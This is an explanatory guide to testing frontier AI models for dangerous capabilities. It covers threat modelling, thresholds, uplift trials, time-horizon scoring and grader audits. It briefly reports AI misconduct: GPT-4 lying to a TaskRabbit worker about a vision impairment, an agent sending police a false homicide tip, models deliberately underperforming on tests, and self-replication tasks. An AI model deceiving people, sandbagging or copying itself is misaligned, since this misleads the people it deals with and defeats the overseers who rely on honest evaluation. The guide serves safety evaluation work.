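# Capability evaluation of frontier AI models: how to test, how to find unexpected behaviour and how often to assess

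## What a capability evaluation is and who carries it out

Capability evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence model to find out what it can do. It mainly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's abilities come from its training, and nobody knows all of them until people test for them. Most are useful, but evaluators concentrate on those that could do great damage if misused or left unsupervised: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, and doing autonomous research on AI itself.

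Developers, government institutes and a few independent organisations run capability evaluations. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

### The model and the software around it

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then turns the raw network into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which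 the model produces answers and the training process rewards those that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, those that prove correct. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test separately.

A model therefore exists in many versions, and each test result applies to only one of them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the safety document that accompanied the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company compared an early version, trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which was trained further against harmful output. The early version gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities. Anyone who tested only the launch version would have underestimated what the underlying model could do.

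On its own, a model only produces output, mostly text. To act, it needs a harness (often called scaffolding), which is software that passes it a task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle. A model whose harness lets it pursue a goal over many steps is an agent. The quality of the harness can change a score considerably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares harnesses on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute could not determine why. In practice, a claim that a model can do a task means that a particular checkpoint did it in a particular harness.

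### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when well prompted and equipped, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, such as cheating on a task or exceeding its instructions. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used this distinction to divide the field in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to assess a model's capability to cause extreme harm and, separately, its propensity to do so.

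Results from the UK AI Security Institute illustrate the difference between what models can do and what they do spontaneously. Its staff test models on simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The staff also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. However, they had no evidence that any of the models they had tested, released up to October 2025, had spontaneously attempted to copy itself or underperform on purpose.

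Capability is easier to demonstrate than propensity, since one genuine success proves that a model can do something. A claim about propensity covers how the model would behave in every setting it might encounter. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it does not object to being shut down, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. Under that rule, a developer can learn from capability tests alone that a model should be treated as highly dangerous, but needs evidence about propensity to argue that the model is safe to release anyway.

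Practical guidance so far is mostly about capability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists propensity tests as a separate kind of test and does not cover them. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

### From a single evaluation to an assessment

An evaluation is a single structured test with tasks, fixed conditions and a scoring rule. A typical example is the UK institute's biology question set, which has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on it. Models first beat the experts in 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded the expert score by about 60%.

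That impressive result does not show whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because something other than a lack of knowledge may hold amateurs back. The institute therefore also ran a human uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who do not. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. This tests the concern much more directly, although a person with a feasible protocol still has to carry it out.

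A capability assessment puts such pieces together: several evaluations, an analysis of them, and a conclusion about whether the model has a particular dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of practice among the large developers who belong to the Forum, distinguishes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one. If it scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe to release, the developer may need to go no further.
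- A bottleneck assessment starts from the skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, for example competence at the laboratory bench, and tests whether the model can supply it.
- A threat simulation has people work through a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and compares how often they succeed.

Developers can take these in order, from least to most effort, though the Forum says they often mix them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar sequence. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A surprising result leads to one or two weeks of tests with manual work, and a serious one leads to several weeks of expert probing and perhaps human studies. The weakness of this approach is that if a quick test misses an ability,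 nobody orders the slower test that would have found it. The institute considers it an open question how well the results of quick tests can substitute for those of slower ones.

The developer then uses the conclusion to apply its safety framework, a published policy that links a model's abilities to safeguards and decisions. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A framework specifies capability thresholds in advance, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks require a set list of safeguards. Others require a second assessment, with the safeguards in place, before the developer may release the model.

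Readers of the wider literature should expect looser vocabulary. Many authors write "benchmark" for a single test and "evaluation" for the whole activity.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on frontier models use "emergent" for two different things. One is an ability that weaker models lack and that seems to appear abruptly in stronger ones. The other is behaviour that developers neither intended nor had a test for. The section on "risky emergent behaviors" in the GPT-4 safety document covers both without distinguishing them, moving from new capabilities in more powerful models to systems that pursue goals nobody specified. It is clearer to call the first meaning an emergent ability and the second unexpected behaviour.

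New capabilities and unexpected behaviour can occur separately. A model might suddenly become good at finding software flaws when its developers had hoped for this and had tests ready. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which is alarming behaviour even though sending a message takes no new skill.

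The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Developers try to predict a large model's abilities by studying smaller ones, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that this is much harder when an ability emerges only at greater scale. Better forecasting would do little about unexpected behaviour, because nobody has yet identified what to forecast. Shevlane and colleagues recommended addressing unexpected behaviour by monitoring models closely after release and writing new evaluations based on the results.

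They also described a case that is easy to mistake for an emergent ability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to work through a problem in steps could greatly improve its results. The gain looks sudden, but it came from a better way of using the model, whose weights had not changed.

### How the practice began

OpenAI has brought in outsiders to attack its systems since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In this practice, called red teaming, people act as adversaries and search for flaws. For GPT-4, the company worked with more than 50 experts in fields from nuclear risk to education.

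One of the groups was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple harness that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. In one test the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 was capable of telling a lie that worked, but it is poor evidence of the model's propensity to lie, because OpenAI hand-picked its examples and one case gives no rate.

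Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. This finding was provisional because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. ARC's evaluation team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the team's work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots, not audits, done under a non-disclosure agreement and with no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

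The team's next results, summarised in *ARC Evals new report*, supported the same conclusion. Casual users seemed highly unlikely to get the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning. But training that a developer did for unrelated reasons could significantly improve the relevant abilities, so a reassuring result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

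*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and proposed tests before, during and after training and again after release. They wanted the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all to carry out tests. Present practice still resembles that plan, though independent auditing is the least developed part.

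### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers have the most access to a model because they hold its weights, its training data and every checkpoint. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could substitute for developers' own testing, but developers also have a commercial interest in the results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, some of them before release, by agreement with the companies. As part of the state, it can draw on national security information that private testers lack. It does not certify models, and it considers the science too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

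Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

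So the centre can see a good deal, but the public sees little of what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed it. In November the Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and found it still without a permanent head. (Transformer's estimate of the gap was smaller, at almost six times.)

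Independent evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. METR is a non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research specialises in deception and hidden aims. METR has gained deeper access since the GPT-4 pilot. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Companies can still limit or end this access.

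### The steps of an assessment

An evaluation follows roughly the order below, whoever carries it out. Evaluators often go back a step or two when a trial run shows that a task is faulty.

1. Model the threats and set the threshold. Which abilities would be dangerous, and at what level?
2. Choose or build the tasks, the human baselines and the scoring rule. What would a given score be evidence of?
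3. Fix the checkpoint, the harness and the computing budget. What exactly is under test?
4. Improve the prompts and tools on practice tasks, separate from the final ones. How well can this model perform?
5. Run a small trial, then the full test, and keep complete logs. What did the model do?
6. Calculate the uncertainty. How far could chance have moved the score?
7. Read the transcripts for cheating, deliberate failure and signs that the model recognised the test. Does the score reflect the ability?
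8. Search beyond the planned tests. What does the model do that nobody thought to ask about?
9. Compare the evidence with the threshold. Does this model need stronger safeguards?
10. Set a date for the next assessment, and the events that would bring it forward. How long will the answer hold?
11. Give outsiders the evidence to check. Would someone with no stake in the result reach the same conclusion?

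## Choosing what to test and where to set the threshold

Evaluators first have to decide which harms to worry about. They do this by threat modelling, which means working out, usually with experts in the field, who could cause serious harm with a model's help, what steps they would take, and what stops them today. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers start from a broad area such as biological weapons and write detailed threat scenarios, drawing on historical cases and on what experts expect models to be able to do.

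OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for choosing which dangers to track closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm. The risk must be measurable. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI found that three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons remained a subject for research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. The framework sets no thresholds for dangers outside the tracked areas.

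### From a threat to a score

Developers and evaluators can work from a threat scenario to a test score. For biological weapons, the scenario might be a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known virus. Experts first identify what stops most such people now, which may be a lack of practical laboratory skill. The developer then describes a threshold in words. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Finally, evaluators choose tasks that serve as a proxy for laboratory skill and decide what score would mean that a lack of skill no longer stops these people.

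The last step, setting the threshold, is the hardest. According to the Forum, one approach is to base it on expert performance. If novices using the model perform far below experts on the key tasks, the obstacle remains. This assumes that the danger becomes unacceptable only near expert level. Developers can also calibrate the threshold against a more realistic study, if one exists, or ask experts for a figure and add a margin.

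The experts may also have picked the wrong obstacle. A model that is poor at inventing new biological threats could still help an attacker in other ways. An attacker could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, to get past an obstacle that neither would get past alone.

### What each kind of assessment can establish

The Forum's three kinds of assessment differ in how much they assume and how much work they take.

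| Assessment | What a reassuring result establishes | Effort | When developers need to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | The model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one with safeguards that the new model will share | Days, mostly automated | The model beats the older ones and may be near a threshold |
| Bottleneck | The model cannot supply at least one skill that the attack requires | A few days to a couple of weeks, including expert review | The model gets past every bottleneck that experts can name |
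| Threat simulation | People with the model do little better at the core of the attack than people without it | Very high, often too high to repeat for every model | No more direct method is widely available |

Developers often assess models below the frontier by comparing them with a more capable model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research, noting that it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison takes little effort and is reasonable if the assessment of Mythos 5 was right. If that assessment was wrong, the error carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by the same comparison.

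Comparison also works badly when a model gains a new kind of ability. A model that can interpret live video of an experiment might help someone do lab work even if its general scores are unremarkable. Close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could also correspond to a large increase in danger.

A threat simulation does not depend on experts having found the right bottleneck, and it can quantify the added risk. But the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and the goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the general level of risk, and then applying the findings to representative models.

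### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this type, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through the main techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to produce a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent protein. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. Participants received no protocol, so they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

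The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, the result is also weak evidence that the models were no help. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% in the AI group and 18.8% in the internet group. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

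The partial results lean towards some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

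The trial supports the limited conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks, and probably did not raise success on a typical task by a factor of more than about 2.6. It also suggests that written help is less useful for doing lab work than for planning it on paper. The UK AI Security Institute's uplift study had found a large benefit, but only for writing protocols.

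The study is much weaker evidence about current models. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Many did not use the models fully, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills are changing. Someone planning an assessment in late 2026 can reuse the design and should expect similarly low success rates without AI, but would need new data to estimate the uplift.

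### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

An easy test can rule out a danger. If every route to an attack requires a certain skill and the model fails a fair test of it, the model cannot supply everything the attack needs. Passing the test shows only that the model has that one skill. To show that the danger is present, evaluators need tasks close enough to a real attack that success would be convincing evidence.

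In a request for proposals due in April 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked researchers to build more tests of the second kind. It gave the example of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that measures skills that come before the most dangerous ones, but does not directly test whether a model can find a valuable zero-day vulnerability (a flaw unknown to the software's makers). Open Philanthropy expected that suitable tasks would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, which makes such tests expensive to build.

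Many models now pass the easy tests but have not been shown to be capable of the dangerous task. A cautious developer treats such a model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons covered by the company's third safety level (ASL-3), so it released the model with that level's safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which reports on their testing.

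Developers also need to leave a safety margin by acting at a score below the one they think marks the danger. Scores contain measurement error, and better prompts and tools often appear soon after release. Progress between models can also be fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. A safety margin can lead developers to apply costly safeguards to a harmless model, but missing a dangerous one would be worse.

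### An early complete design

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol that started with a threat model and ended with a threshold. It covered AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without relying on people for the difficult parts. Such a system did not need harmful aims of its own, since someone who stole its weights could direct it. METR left other dangers, such as advice to would-be bioterrorists, to separate evaluations.

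METR wanted a small team to be able to run the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. In its answers to questions it gave a tighter figure of under $2 million, and reckoned that a company running ten a year would spend $20 million. The procedure was:

1. Improve the model's prompts, tools and training on practice tasks.
2. Run it on separate test tasks, which take skilled people anything from a minute to 256 hours. Allow it computing worth at least twice the cost of the human labour.
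3. Read the failed runs to check that the task or the software was not at fault.
4. Combine the results into one score.
5. Adjust the score for gains that might come later, and compare it with the threshold for the planned action, such as releasing the model or training a stronger one.

To compute the score, METR sorted tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, with level *n* holding tasks that take people between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, *L*. The score in hours is 4ᴸ/60. In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two. Its total is 3.34, which gives a score of about 1.7 hours.

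A single score can hide an odd pattern of results. In another of METR's examples, a model scores 2.8 hours but fails 30% of tasks that take people several minutes and completes 20% of those that take a month. METR advised evaluators to treat that score as misleading and look for a fault.

METR offered only one threshold, which it called very conservative. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using it, releasing it or scaling it by up to four times in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A score above one hour did not show that a model was dangerous, and METR thought the right response would often be to pause and build better tests before adopting expensive safeguards. It also recognized that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wanted.

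### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two levels. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with these abilities. Critical covers abilities that could create a new kind of threat. These require safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

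In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck on large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

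OpenAI reached its verdict on GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" of Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

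Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

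This is good evidence that the danger is present, because the model broke real, well-defended software. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI had to judge whether the ability would extend to others, and it took the cautious view that it would. In the same announcement, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions initially restricted to a small group of testers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the rules, so they may soon change.

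### Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic has placed several recent models between the two. In its system card for *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". The lower level still has practical effects. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model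 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

No single score determines whether a model crosses the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the verdict rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and considered its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. That may be the most relevant evidence available for a threshold about replacing rare experts, but other judges could reach a different verdict.

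Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The threshold once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic changed this to substituting for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called the change a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet. Under the old wording, a CB-2 verdict would have been harder to avoid, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

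### Making the judgement open to challenge

A fair criticism of thresholds written in words is that the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the model has crossed them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Numerical thresholds would not remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the number. Even after their trial, Hong and colleagues noted that there is no consensus on how much help for novices counts as meaningful.

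In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their conclusions and defend them to outside experts. They listed three main assumptions behind a claim that an existing model is safe: that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Claims about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on. If a developer could not justify its assumptions, regulators would stop further development.

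Applied strictly, Barnett and Thiergart's proposal could halt frontier development even if no test had found a danger. They thought developers might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, who are limited to methods that other people can anticipate. They saw no current way to justify them for AI acting on its own, since it might find a route that nobody had considered.

Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the power to halt development. For the CB-2 verdict, Anthropic would have to defend the claims that scarce expertise limits the development of new weapons, that its testers drew out the model's full capability, and that a model that gives poor advice in an exercise would also do so in a real project. An outside biologist could then challenge any of these claims.

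## Building the tasks, the human baselines and the scoring

Once evaluators know which ability worries them, and how much of it would matter, they need tasks that measure it. A public benchmark may do for a first look, but few match the exact skill in a threat scenario, and models may have met the answers in training. Building a new set takes eight steps, some of which overlap:

1. Collect tasks from the work itself, such as real flaws in real software or problems that laboratory staff have had to solve. Write down which part of the threat each task stands for.
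2. Spread the tasks over difficulty, from some that current models nearly always pass to some that no model can do.
3. Have people with the right background attempt them, and record failures as well as times.
4. Write the grader, which is the program, answer key or marking guide that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
5. Hold part of the set back, so that nobody can train a model or tune a harness on it.
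6. Check whether tasks or answers have leaked into training data.
7. Have someone who did not write the tasks audit them. Repeat the audit once there are models' attempts to read.
8. Start building the replacement before the best models reach the top.

### Measuring people

Evaluators should choose the people for their human baselines to fit the threat. If they are concerned that a model could replace rare experts, they need to time those experts. METR's tests mainly cover software and AI research, and its baseline is a generally skilled programmer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, mentions an estimate that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. A "ten-hour task" may therefore be an hour's work for the person who would normally do it.

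Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If half of all attempts fail, getting three successful times for one 40-hour task takes about 240 hours of skilled work, so evaluators often estimate the times instead. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite with 228 tasks. METR put 31 of them at eight hours or more of human work, but had measured human times for only 5 of those.

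*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how much errors in the human times affect the models' scores. For each task with measured times, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. This ignores the people who failed, although their failures suggest that the task is harder than the average implies. Including the failures raised the models' scores by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true score of a model rated at ten hours might be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

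The estimated speed of progress was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks alike changes every model's score by the same factor, so it does not alter the trend. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might alter the trend.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR's 2024 protocol grouped tasks by length and averaged the success rates within each group. Since early 2025, METR has instead fitted a curve and used it to summarise each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

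The method assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the logarithm of human time increases:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Rewriting the formula in terms of log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), gives the 80% horizon. The log-odds equal β(log₂ h − log₂ t), so they fall by β each time the task length doubles. At an 80% success rate, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon, or h × 2^(−1.39/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

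Suppose a model solves 36 of 40 tasks that take people one hour (90%) and two of five tasks that take people 16 hours (40%).

- The log-odds are 2.20 at one hour and −0.41 at 16 hours.
- There are four doublings between one hour and 16, so the log-odds fall by about 0.65 per doubling. This is β.
- They reach zero 2.20/0.65 = 3.4 doublings above one hour, so the 50% horizon is about 10 hours.
- They reach 1.39 after (2.20 − 1.39)/0.65 = 1.25 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours.

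Real suites contain tasks of many lengths, and no curve passes through every observed success rate, so a program finds the curve that makes the recorded successes and failures most likely.

### Why the top end is so uncertain

In the example, only five tasks determine the top of the curve. The table shows what happens if the model does better on those five while its results on the one-hour tasks stay the same.

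| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 1,800 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 of 5 | None | None |

One more success triples the 50% horizon, and another raises it to most of a working year. If the model solves all five, the fitted curve no longer falls as tasks get longer, so it gives no usable horizon. The evaluators can then report only that the model's ability extends beyond their tasks. The 80% horizon is steadier because it depends more on the many shorter tasks.

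METR has had the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were hard enough to set an upper limit. Adding long tasks helps. When METR went from 14 tasks of eight hours or more to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

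A few tasks can also lower a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes despite succeeding on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model got nothing right in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures lowered the fitted curve. The suite seems to have had only six samples in that range. Most of them came from hacking contests, so the estimate may partly reflect a weakness in one subject. Evaluators can guard against this by mixing subjects at every length and by publishing the success rate for each length next to the fitted curve.

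### Writing the grader and auditing it

Automatic graders, such as software tests or a comparison with a known answer, are cheap and consistent. Open-ended work needs experts with a marking guide, or a second model whose marks the evaluators have compared with those of experts. Evaluators should test any grader before using it. It should pass the reference solution and fail both an empty attempt and a plausible wrong answer. It should also pass a correct solution that uses a different method from the reference, which graders often wrongly reject.

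Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench, rejected correct solutions even though people had checked the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests. For example, a test can require a particular function name that the problem description never mentions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If those tests rejected every solution written without seeing the answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have seen them. Because OpenAI picked problems that models failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362, and the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, which turn up among the problems that models passed.

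OpenAI later found faults in about 30% of the 731 problems it examined in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. A correct answer scores nothing if the answer key is wrong, and few people can spot such an error on problems this hard.

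Even experienced evaluators have to repair many of their tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR revised 53 of its original 170 tasks and removed another 15, together 40% of the suite. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and easy ways for a model to cheat. Half of the revised tasks got a new estimate of how long they take a human.

Faults can push a score in either direction, and an audit has to look in different places for each.

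| Fault | Effect on the result | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct solutions, or the answer key is wrong | Too low, and no honest model can reach 100% | Read the failures, and have a second expert solve the task |
| The description leaves out something the grader requires | Too low, except for models that have seen the original solution | Give the task to someone who does not know the answer |
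| The grader accepts wrong or dishonest solutions | Too high | Read the successes, and submit wrong solutions on purpose |
| Tasks or answers leaked into training data | Too high on the leaked tasks | Compare with new tasks of similar difficulty |
| The estimated human times are too long | The horizon is too long, although the success rate is right | Time more people, and count failed attempts |
| The suite has too few hard tasks | The best models look alike | Check the success rate on the hardest group |

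Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it. Yet many evaluators read successful attempts more carefully than failed ones, because success seems more surprising. Before evaluators conclude that a model is below the threshold, an expert should read its failed attempts at the tasks closest to that threshold.

### Leaks into training data

A model that has seen a task in training may remember the solution. This is called contamination, and repeating the test does not correct it. The OpenAI audit found that frontier models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training.

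Developers can search their training data for the text of a task. Outsiders usually cannot, but they can check whether a model can continue a task from its first few lines or supply details that appear only in the solution. A stronger check is to test the model on new tasks written after its training data ends and see whether its score drops. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra on more recent browser flaws.

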